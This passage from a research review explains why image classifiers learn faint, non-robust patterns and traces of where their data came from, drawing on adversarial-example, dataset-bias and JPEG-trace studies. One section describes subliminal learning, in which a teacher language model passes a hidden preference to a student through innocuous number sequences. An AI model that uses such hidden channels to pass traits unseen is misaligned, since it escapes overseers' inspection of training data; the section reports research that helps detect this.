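The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

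| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs made up most of the successful examples at the smallest size, although 66.5% of attacks on the ordinary network failed at that size. At 8/255, a common limit in this research, nearly every successful example also affected the other networks. The shares depend on the cut-off, and with a stricter threshold of 0.01, the share of bugs at 1/255 was 23.1%. The researchers expect bugs and feature-based examples to lie on a continuum.

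Two further results suggest that the score measures a real difference. The researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the training images, so the network should have learned features that survive such changes. When they applied the same changes to ordinary adversarial examples, the attacked network still classified them as the target class 95.1% of the time. For examples built with Nakkiran's method, it did so only 3.9% of the time and gave the original image's class 85.7% of the time.

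Sharpness-aware training made bugs rarer, but manipulating shared features still took the same average change of 0.013 per pixel value. Adversarial training raised that figure to 0.051. A training method can therefore remove many bugs without making a network less dependent on faint, predictive patterns.

Crawford and colleagues call the shared patterns "data features", but their test supports a narrower conclusion because all five networks had the same architecture and training images. The test can show that a pattern does not depend on one set of random starting weights. However, the networks could still share a preference that other designs lack, or have all learned a chance regularity in their training images.

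### Are the faint patterns parts of visible ones?

Agreement between networks does not show what the shared patterns are. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish two things a non-robust feature may respond to. One is an artefact of how the data were collected, unrelated to the visible object. The other is a small part of something people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The texture alone means little to a person and is easy to disrupt, but it occurs where dogs occur. They describe features of this second kind as entangled with robust ones.

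To test whether robust and non-robust features were entangled, they trained networks on relabelled images with fixed targets, so that only non-robust features pointed to the right class. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's representation, so that, as far as possible, only robust features were useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done worse than chance, because they had learned to link the robust features to the wrong classes.

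They did better than chance on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, accuracy on the rebuilt images ranged from 11.1% to 14.3%, depending on how robust the source network was. On ImageNet-9, a set of small ImageNet photographs in nine classes, accuracy ranged from 21.8% to 24.4%, compared with about 11% for guessing. Springer and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because the misleading robust features pulled accuracy down.

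The test depends on how completely the rebuilding removes unrelated non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on a robust dataset pick up non-robust features again. With changes of up to 8/255, such a network classified 2.0% of images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Fewer than a tenth of the successful examples were bugs by the 0.10 threshold. Their explanation also relies on entanglement. They think robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, so an image cannot easily contain robust features without also containing non-robust ones.

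Entanglement affects whether a pattern holds up on new data. The texture of a dog's nose will appear in next year's photographs of dogs if the camera can record it, whereas an artefact of one website may not. The experiments by Springer and colleagues show that some non-robust features are durable, like the nose texture. They don't show that most are, and others may be artefacts.

Networks sometimes disagree, partly because many small parts of a dog predict "dog" about equally well. One network may rely on the nose and another on the fur. Springer and colleagues tested an ordinary network on images rebuilt from the representations of other networks. Its accuracy was 58.3% when the other network was also ordinary, and 79.9% when the other network had received very mild adversarial training, against changes with an L2 norm of up to 1/16. Targeted adversarial examples also transferred far better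 from mildly robust networks than from ordinary ones.

Robust features therefore seem to be more widely shared, up to a point. With much stronger adversarial training, against changes of up to 1, accuracy on the rebuilt images fell back to 56.3%. The second network may have learned a different part of the same object, so a failure to transfer is weak evidence against a pattern.

### Do other training methods use the same features?

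All the networks so far learned from labels. Li and colleagues, who doubt that non-robust features are real, argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. Their test covers four training methods:

- Supervised learning predicts the labels.
- Contrastive learning gives similar representations to differently cropped or recoloured versions of one image and different representations to different images.
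- Masked image modelling fills in hidden patches.
- Diffusion models restore images after someone has added random noise.

The table gives relative usefulness, which is the accuracy from the robust or non-robust dataset divided by the accuracy from the original images. A feature's cross-paradigm usefulness is its lowest relative usefulness across the four methods, so a feature that fails under even one method gets a low score.

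| Dataset | Masked modelling | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 |

The gap between robust and non-robust features is wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, than on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues give overall scores of 0.672 and 0.134 for Tiny-ImageNet, but the lowest values in their rows are 0.691 and 0.074. With supervised learning on CIFAR-10, the non-robust dataset did slightly better than the robust one.

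Adversarial examples also transferred well between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a class.

But a method can also ignore a real pattern because learning it barely reduces the method's training loss. The faint checkerboard described earlier shifts each pixel by one grey level, while random variation has a standard deviation of 50 levels, so the pattern accounts for about 0.04% of the variance in each pixel. Learning the checkerboard would reduce the average squared error of a network trained to fill in missing pixels by at most that fraction, so training would do little to make the network learn it. Yet the same checkerboard identifies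 the class 97.7% of the time. Contrastive learning goes further by training a network to discard whatever cropping and recolouring change.

Li and colleagues also built non-robust datasets from networks that had learned without labels, and the results fit this reading. Data built from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy when another contrastive network trained on it, but 18.71% with supervised learning and 10.09%, no better than guessing, with masked modelling. Each method probably has its own fragile features. Failure under another method seems a poor test of whether a feature is real, because the features that contrastive learning finds would fail it too.

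The division is not absolute either, because part of the poor transfer comes from details of the attack. When Li and colleagues attacked the standard contrastive loss, a classifier's accuracy fell only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simplified attack, which pushed an image's representation away from its original value, reduced accuracy to 33.20%, and a direct attack on the classifier's own loss reduced it to 0.78%.

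The cross-paradigm test is better at confirming a pattern than at ruling one out. If a pattern helps networks trained in four different ways, it is unlikely to be specific to any one of them. A pattern can fail the test for several reasons, including the mismatch between labels and visible content in the non-robust dataset, and none of these reasons shows whether the pattern would still predict the label in images from another source.

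### Hidden signals between related language models

Agreement between learners is weaker evidence when they are related. One example is what Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, in which one language model, the teacher, is instructed to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Another model, the student, trains on these numbers, which never mention cats, and sometimes begins to favour cats as well.

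Cloud and colleagues found transfer when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when their starting weights were independent. Their mathematical explanation is that if two networks start with the same weights, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. The numbers then carry information about the teacher's weights that a model with different weights may be unable to use.

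Several studies from 2026 support the limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences transfer between the Qwen and OLMo model families, in either direction, and found that none did. The student named the teacher's favourite animal at most 1.3 percentage points more often than it originally had, and in four of the six tests it did so less often.

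*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same limit for a skill. A teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated questions, and a student with the same base model became better at counting letters after training on the answers. A student from another family, Nemotron, reached only 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

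In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show that subliminal learning does not strictly require the teacher and student to share a starting point. They ran thousands of number-sequence experiments with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, varying what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

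| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither (both Pythia models) | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither (one Pythia, one OLMo model) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these shares was far above chance. But the typical effect between unrelated models was small, and some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

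To find the signal itself, Tang and colleagues also measured how often each number appeared at the start of the teacher's sequences, then generated new sequences by drawing every number at those rates. Students trained on these artificial sequences still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Part of the hidden signal is therefore an ordinary statistic that anyone could compute from the data, though a person looking at the counts would not know that they were linked to an animal.

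These experiments concern the preferences of language models, so they provide little direct evidence about image features. But they show that a student model can learn from a pattern that is real, invisible to people and present in new samples from the same teacher, yet carries information only about the teacher. When two copies of one model respond to the same signal, their responses are closer to one observation than to two independent ones. Networks that differ in their starting weights, design and training data provide better evidence.

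### Can people use these patterns after all?

People learn to see without training on any benchmark, which makes them unusually independent learners. Adversarial perturbations may influence people who do not notice them, although most research on adversarial examples assumes that the perturbations mean nothing to people because the pictures look unchanged.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether people respond to the same patterns as networks in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, because these were the most likely to also work on a different kind of visual system. They showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations made people choose the wrong class more often. The same perturbations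 turned upside down caused fewer errors, so a general loss of picture quality cannot explain the whole effect. However, the perturbations were larger than most of those described above, and people could notice them on a screen.

In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. Across eight experiments, people picked the machine's label over the alternatives more often than chance, even for some images that looked like television static. In *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and ran five new experiments. They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the choice of images and alternative labels, and no agreement for some methods of generating images. Many of the images in these studies were nonsense patterns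 or had visible changes, so the results provide little evidence about faint signals in normal photographs.

In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two differently perturbed versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People had no time limit, and they chose the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels out of 255. The researchers attribute this to statistical regularities of natural images that affect both people and networks.

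Some of these patterns are thus imperceptible only in that people don't notice them or can't describe them. That small human bias is also some evidence that the patterns belong to the objects, because an artifact of how one website compressed its frog pictures should not make a picture look more like a frog to someone who has never seen those files. But the bias is weak and appears only on average over many choices, so it can't show whether any particular feature that a network uses belongs to the objects.

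### When every network learns the same trace

Networks lack this independence when their images come from the same source. In the earlier example with two cues, an invisible trace matched the label 95% of the time at source A and 10% of the time at source B. Suppose a hundred teams each collect their own images from A and train a network with a different architecture. If every network learns the best way to combine the two cues, all hundred will follow the trace. At B, they will agree on every image and be wrong on 90% of them.

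Tests of transfer would not reveal the problem. A perturbation that imitated the trace would fool all hundred networks, and a new network could learn from the relabelled images. The trace would count as a feature of the data by Crawford and colleagues' measure, and it is a real feature of the images from A. Training the networks on separate sets of images would not help either if every set came from A. Exposing the trace would require training or testing at least some of the networks on images gathered in another way.

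## How does a network learn traces of where its data came from?

A network usually learns traces of its data's source by accident, while training to recognise something else. Researchers can study this ability directly by training a model to predict the source. Torralba and Efros (2011) did this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, calling the game "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple linear classifier, not a neural network, on 1,000 images from each of twelve popular collections to identify an image's collection. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing.

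Part of the explanation is that some collections held mostly city scenes and others single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from five collections, and the classifier still picked the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Even the cars differed visibly, as one collection leaned towards side views and another towards racing cars. These differences also made ordinary recognition less accurate. When the researchers trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others, the average score fell from 53.4% to 27.5%.

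In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with neural networks and much larger collections. Their main test used YFCC (photographs from the website Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). A network trained on a million images from each collection identified the source of 84.7% of new images, where guessing would give 33.3%. A network with 7,000 weights, compared with about 25 million in a standard ResNet-50, reached 72.4%.

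People found the task hard. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4% accuracy, even though they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked.

### Content or resolution?

Liu and He conclude that the networks learned general patterns specific to each collection, some of them related to what the images show. They first ruled out memorisation. When they drew three sets of images at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart, it could memorise small training sets but did no better than chance on new images. They then tested whether the networks had learned anything about objects. They took a network trained only to identify which collection an image came from, and trained a linear classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes on top of it. The classifier reached 27.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% using a network with random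 weights and 76.7% using one trained with a good self-supervised method.

To test for marks left by file processing, Liu and He damaged all the training and test images in the same way. Accuracy was still 78.1% with heavy blurring, 75.1% with strong noise and 78.4% with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They infer that such marks are not the main cause. But blur and noise weaken some marks more than others, and the test with random "collections" can't rule them out, because a processing mark also generalises to new images from the same source.

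In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) attribute much of the result to the original size of the images, which Liu and He did not isolate. DataComp has many small images, while CC has many that are around 640 pixels across. Developers resize all images to one size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, before training, but this does not erase the difference because enlarged small images are smoother than shrunken large ones.

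In their most direct test, they gave procedurally generated textures with no objects to three networks of different designs, all trained to tell the three collections apart. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-by-100-pixel textures to DataComp and 49% to 57% of the 640-by-640-pixel textures to CC. Image size alone can therefore affect which collection a network chooses. The test can't show how much size matters in a real photograph, where the network can also use the content.

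In two further tests, Saleknia and Sabokrou changed the images the networks trained on. In one, they shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, to disturb the traces left by the original resizing. In the other, they kept only the residual, which is the difference between an image and a copy resized to 224 by 224 pixels and back.

| Network | Ordinary images | Resized twice | Residuals only |
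|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.2% | 70.9% | 88.5% |
| MViTv2 | 86.5% | 68.4% | 89.4% |
| EfficientViT | 85.0% | 71.6% | 88.9% |

The residuals gave the highest accuracy, which fits the idea that resizing leaves strong traces. A small image loses little detail when it is resized to 224 pixels and back, so its residual is faint, while the residual of a large photograph shows sharp outlines. But those outlines also show the objects in the photograph, so the residuals do not separate traces of resizing from content. The double-resizing test has a similar weakness, because shrinking an image also destroys real detail.

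Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to produce similar representations of an image after cropping or recolouring, which should make it less sensitive to size and colour. They reduced each representation to 20 numbers, used a standard algorithm to sort the images into three clusters without the source labels, and matched clusters to collections to maximise accuracy. They checked the procedure on DataComp images and copies of them enlarged by a program that adds plausible detail, which changes the resolution but not the content.

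| Method | Three collections | Originals and enlarged copies |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Clustering, no source labels | 46.95% | 50.01% |
| Linear classifier on the same representations | 66.91% | 76.61% |
| DINOv2 with further training on source labels | 85.67% | 95.36% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ in content far less than the supervised results suggest. This may go too far. In the check with enlarged copies, the linear classifier scored 76.61%, so DINOv2's representations do contain a trace of the enlargement, but clustering missed it completely. Clustering may also miss real differences in content, since it groups images by whatever varies most. Suppose one collection contains only terriers and vans, and another only spaniels and hatchbacks. An algorithm asked for two clusters would probably separate dogs from vehicles and score 50%,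 even though content alone distinguishes the collections perfectly. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried every number of clusters from two to ten and found only a weak match to the collections each time, but web images cover far more than ten subjects. They also acknowledge that the method depends on the network supplying the representations, and that fields such as medical imaging may lack a suitable one.

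In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) present evidence for larger differences in content. They converted images from the same three collections into forms that keep only some kinds of information, then trained a new classifier on each form.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Images compressed and rebuilt by another network | 77.4% |
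| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Coarse structure only | 70.4% |
| Maps showing the type of object at each point | 69.8% |
| One-sentence captions | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

A classifier that sees only captions cannot detect JPEG marks or resizing directly, though image quality might influence what the captioning program writes. Its 63.8% accuracy is well above both the 46.95% from clustering and the volunteers' 45.4%. People evidently overlook differences in subject matter as well, so their poor performance does not prove that networks rely on invisible marks.

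The collections therefore differ both in content and in invisible traces. Adding up the accuracies can't show how much each cue contributes, because the cues overlap. For example, a product photograph on a white background may also be small. High accuracy at naming the source shows only that some difference exists, and identifying it takes further tests.

### What cameras and files leave in the pixels

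Resolution is one of many traces. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each one, more coarsely at lower quality settings. It can also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Resizing computes each new pixel from several old ones, which correlates neighbouring values in a regular pattern. Cameras differ in their lenses, sensors and built-in sharpening, and photographers choose different apertures and exposure times.

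In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined whether such traces survive inside networks that nobody trained to detect them. They froze the weights of 47 existing networks and trained a linear classifier on each network's representations of images to predict how the images had been processed. The strongest results came from networks trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP. With some of these, the classifier picked the correct JPEG setting out of six more than 80% of the time.

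Camera traces are harder to isolate because people use different cameras for different subjects. The researchers therefore covered the central 95% of each photograph, which left too little for the networks to recognise objects, and put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training data or the test data. The classifier still identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained network, and more than 30% of the time with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

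These traces also affect which images a network treats as similar. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then used each network to search a database for the second photograph, given the first. The search succeeded less often when the other photographs in the database came from the same type of camera as the first photograph. For one network, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 85%.

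### How a trace becomes a cue for a class

A network can represent a trace without using it to classify, but the trace becomes useful when it appears more often in some classes than in others. Mandala (2026), in *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis*, found that in CASIA v2.0, a collection for training programs to detect doctored photographs, 60% of the doctored images were TIFF files and none of the authentic images were. Given one doctored and one authentic image, a program that only flagged TIFFs as suspicious would rank the doctored one higher in 60% of pairs and tie in the rest. That gives a score of 0.80 on a standard scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hiding the file names would not fully solve the problem, because a TIFF that has never been through JPEG compression has different pixels from an image that has.

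Larger collections contain weaker associations of the same kind. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, measured them with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 when two sets of categories are independent to 1 when they are as closely linked as possible:

V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) ).

Here χ² measures how far the counts depart from independence, n is the number of images, and k is the smaller of the number of classes and the number of settings. V between JPEG settings and classes was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000.

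Both values are small, and part of each may be due to chance. Even with no real association, random variation would produce a V of about 0.03 in a collection with ImageNet-1k's number of images and classes, and about 0.04 for ImageNet-21k. Correcting for this doesn't change which collection has the higher value. Across four network designs, networks trained on ImageNet-21k also encoded more information about processing and cameras, and this information interfered more with their recognition of classes. But ImageNet-21k is larger and more varied in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause.

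Stojnić and colleagues therefore varied the association themselves. They defined 22 JPEG settings by combining 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour, and randomly assigned one setting to each class in ImageNet-1k. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and otherwise one of the 22 at random. V is then roughly equal to p. They trained a new ResNet-50 at each of seven values of p, from 0 to 100%.

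Even a weak association can lower a network's loss. If p were 4.7%, for example, a class's own setting would appear in about 9.0% of its images and in about 4.3% of the images of a class with a different setting. Detecting that setting would therefore roughly double the odds of the first class relative to the second. At p = 100%, the setting would narrow the choice from 1,000 classes to about 45, and the network would still have to look at the object to choose among them. Associations in real collections are less regular, so their effect may differ from this example even at the same V.

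As p rose, the networks' representations contained more information about the JPEG setting, and the setting interfered more with recognition. When the researchers recompressed the test set by the same rule as the training set, accuracy rose with p. On the original test images, which lacked the artificial link, a weak link in training made no noticeable difference, but stronger links lowered accuracy increasingly. A held-out test set with the same link would therefore have made the networks that relied on it most look the best.

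The networks also became more sensitive to traces that the researchers had not manipulated, such as resizing and the make of the camera. In a ResNet-50 trained on the original images, information about processing was strong in the early layers and declined in the deeper ones, so the network apparently learns to discard it. When classes were strongly linked to JPEG compression, this information kept increasing in the deeper layers. Stojnić and colleagues infer that such networks come to rely on low-level traces in general. They found similar effects with two other network designs and when they linked classes to resizing instead of JPEG compression.

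The comparison between the original images and p = 0 is harder to interpret. Random recompression breaks any link between settings and classes, but it also trains the network on each class at many settings, so the network could learn to ignore the settings. The rise from p = 0 to p = 100% is better evidence that the link matters, because the researchers used the same 22 settings throughout.

### Captions and camera settings

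The same process could occur without a fixed list of classes. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, have metadata that records the camera and its settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that the settings varied with the topic. For example, football pictures tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players.

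The researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million images that differed in how strongly an image's topic was associated with its combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. The association (V) was 0.255 in the first set, a random sample. They weakened it to 0.166 in the second by evening out the topics for each combination, and strengthened it to 0.396 in the third by keeping only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination. They then trained networks from scratch on each set to match images with captions.

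Networks trained on the set with the strongest association showed the most interference from camera type and recognised objects least accurately. Those trained on the set with the weakest association recognised objects most accurately and tended to show the least interference. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting camera settings from the representations followed no clear pattern. Selecting images by topic may also have changed the variety of content in each set, which could explain part of the difference in object recognition. The results agree with the JPEG experiment, but they are weaker evidence because the researchers chose among existing photographs instead of altering the trace in otherwise identical ones.

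### Can training remove the traces?

Augmentation means altering training images at random while keeping their labels. If a network sees the same class in many different colours and degrees of sharpness, a faint trace becomes a less dependable cue. Ramos and colleagues noticed that networks trained without labels, which usually rely on heavy augmentation, carried the fewest traces. To test whether augmentation was the reason, they trained a CLIP-style network with and without randomly changing the images' colours, converting them to grey and blurring them. These changes greatly reduced traces of processing and had a smaller, less consistent effect on traces of cameras. Augmentation is not the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another caption-trained network, encodes relatively little about JPEG settings although it was trained without heavy augmentation.

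Stojnić and colleagues applied the same three changes while training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k. They also developed a correction for networks that have already finished training. It adds one linear layer after the network's representation and alternates between two steps:

- A classifier learns to predict the JPEG setting from the output of the new layer.
- The new layer then changes so that this classifier can no longer tell the settings apart, while staying close to the original representation and pushing apart images that share a setting.

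The table compares the two methods. Interference from JPEG or resizing is the difference in accuracy between two cases. In the first, the training images of the correct class have the same processing as the test image. In the second, the training images of all other classes do. Interference from camera type is the corresponding difference in the search for paired photographs.

| | Ordinary training | Added augmentation | Later correction | Both |
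|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at recognising classes | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy at predicting JPEG setting (chance 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Accuracy at predicting resizing (chance 33.3%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Accuracy at predicting camera maker (chance 11.1%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Interference from JPEG (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
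| Interference from resizing (points) | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Interference from camera type (points) | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Together, the methods nearly eliminated interference from JPEG settings and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. All the traces remained detectable above chance, so the network still encoded them but depended on them less. The correction used only JPEG labels, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras.

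That result seems to conflict with a warning from Saleknia and Sabokrou, who compare removing traces to whac-a-mole because a network that can no longer use one trace finds another. The difference probably lies in the task. Their networks were trained to identify the source of the data, so learning any remaining trace lowered the loss. Learning a substitute trace helps less when a network is trained to recognise objects, provided that the remaining traces are only weakly linked to the classes.

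Augmentation also raised accuracy on three altered versions of ImageNet: from 44.2% to 45.0% on artificially damaged photographs, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artworks and other renditions, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. This may be partly because the networks relied less on traces, but training on grey and recoloured images would probably help a network recognise a black-and-white sketch anyway. The later correction improved many existing networks on these tests, with the largest gains in those most sensitive to traces, but it sometimes worsened less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

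### When the trace is the answer

Traces are legitimate evidence of how someone made an image, even though they are a misleading shortcut for recognising what it shows. Stojnić and colleagues gave real and AI-generated images to their ResNet-50s and labelled each one according to the most similar example in the network's representation. Networks trained on images whose JPEG settings were strongly linked to their classes detected generated images better than the network trained on the original ImageNet. This may help explain why CLIP, which is also sensitive to traces, works well as a detector.

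Generated images may carry traces too. The researchers trained a network only on pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, all saved with the same JPEG settings. The network was about as sensitive to processing as one trained on real photographs. They suggest that the generator had learned to reproduce the traces that accompany each subject. But training on a single JPEG setting could produce the same result, because the network never had to learn to ignore differences between settings.

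### Traces that are not fine detail

Most of the traces above are faint and fine-grained, but a network can also learn where its data came from using broad, smooth variation. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies that form gradual shading to high frequencies that form sharp edges and fine texture. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that a network uses to identify a class while ignoring most of what defines that class.

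In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested which frequencies networks learn first. They created four sets of artificial images, and in each set one class contained waves from only a single band of frequencies. The networks learned to recognise that class first, whether its band was the lowest or the highest. With photographs, the networks quickly learned to recognise zebras, which have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds, whose pictures are weak at almost all frequencies. Networks therefore learn whichever frequencies best separate the classes, whether those carry fine or coarse detail.

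The researchers then kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for a given class. Networks could still recognise container ships and Siamese cats from what remained, but they also tended to give these labels to other images filtered the same way. Larger networks and common kinds of augmentation did not fully prevent such shortcuts. Some of these shortcuts, such as a zebra's stripes, are features of the object rather than traces of the data's source.

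In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images in which texture identifies the class, including microscope images of tissue, fabrics and types of ground. The networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, which the researchers attribute to background features such as shading and camera effects. When they removed these frequencies from the training and test images and trained new networks, accuracy on held-out images improved by up to 10%. A ResNet-50's accuracy on the tissue images rose from 84% to 88%. The gain was only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, where shape matters more.

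Here the easy cue kept the networks from learning better ones. This is worse than the shortcuts described so far, which at least help on data from the same source. According to earlier theoretical work cited by Şirin and colleagues, this happens because a simple cue pushes the weights in the same direction for image after image, while the pushes from a complex cue partly cancel. The networks therefore learn the simple cue faster, even if it predicts less well.

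Depending on low frequencies also made the networks less reliable in artificial fog, which mainly alters those frequencies. Fog reduced accuracy by up to 70% on the texture tasks, and networks trained without the lowest frequencies did up to 40% better in it. Slight blurring, which mainly removes high frequencies, did little harm to the original networks because they hardly used fine detail. These results don't prove that the low frequencies contained traces of the source, since removing them also removes any low-frequency shading that belongs to the material itself.

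Reducing the pictures of ground from 224 to 56 pixels across made the problem worse, raising the lowest frequency's contribution to accuracy from 28% to 47%. Removing fine detail therefore does not always remove source traces. Blurring the training images made the networks of Stojnić and colleagues less sensitive to JPEG compression and resizing, but it would barely change a camera's characteristic shading.

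## What happens to these patterns when the data change?

Networks can predict the labels of held-out images from non-robust features, but those images come from the same source as the training images. Researchers can test how well these features work on other data by training a network on them alone and testing it on changed images. More often, they compare an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, which relies less on non-robust features. That comparison is harder to interpret because adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses.

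### A new test set collected the old way

The mildest change is to use new images gathered by the same procedure. Other researchers built one such set, CIFAR-10.1, to check whether years of tuning on the CIFAR-10 test set had inflated reported accuracies. Ilyas and colleagues used it to test the networks they had trained on perturbed, relabelled photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 |
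|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 55% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 44% |

For many earlier networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 was roughly a linear function of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both scores in the last column are above that line, but the line comes from networks with much higher accuracy, so it is only a rough guide here. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, so each score has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The drop with random targets is too large to be explained by that error, but the difference between the two scores with fixed targets is not.

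Good performance on CIFAR-10.1 is weak evidence that a network's features are general. The test set was designed to copy CIFAR-10's collection process, and its pictures come from the same large store of small web images. Any trace of compression or resizing in that store is probably in both test sets, so a network that relied on those traces could have done well on both.

### Corrupted medical images

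Mouton and colleagues changed the images much more. They used five sets of small medical images from MedMNIST: tissue samples, retinal scans, chest X-rays, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound. For each set they trained an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network, and a network given only perturbed images with random target labels. They tested all three on the original test images and on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same images with changes such as blur, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that a common class doesn't dominate the score.

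| | PathMNIST (tissue) | OctMNIST (retina) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 11% | 25% |
| Ordinary network, original images | 88.55% | 82.90% |
| Adversarially trained network, original images | 76.08% | 72.60% |
| Ordinary network, corrupted images | 24.89% | 27.72% |
| Adversarially trained network, corrupted images | 45.78% | 60.90% |

On corrupted retinal scans, the ordinary network did barely better than guessing, while the adversarially trained network lost only about 12 points. Networks trained only on non-robust features reached 59.24% accuracy on the original tissue images. On corrupted images, networks trained on those features did only slightly better than chance in four of the five sets.

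The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. Non-robust features alone gave 81.62% on the original images, close to the adversarially trained network's 83.68%, and they still worked well after corruption. Unlike on the other four sets, the adversarially trained network was not the best of the three on the corrupted images.

One possible reason is that non-robust features aren't always fine details. If pneumonia makes a whole lung slightly brighter, an adversary can cancel the difference by changing each pixel a little, but blur and compression barely affect it. Leaked robust features may also have helped, because the targets were random.

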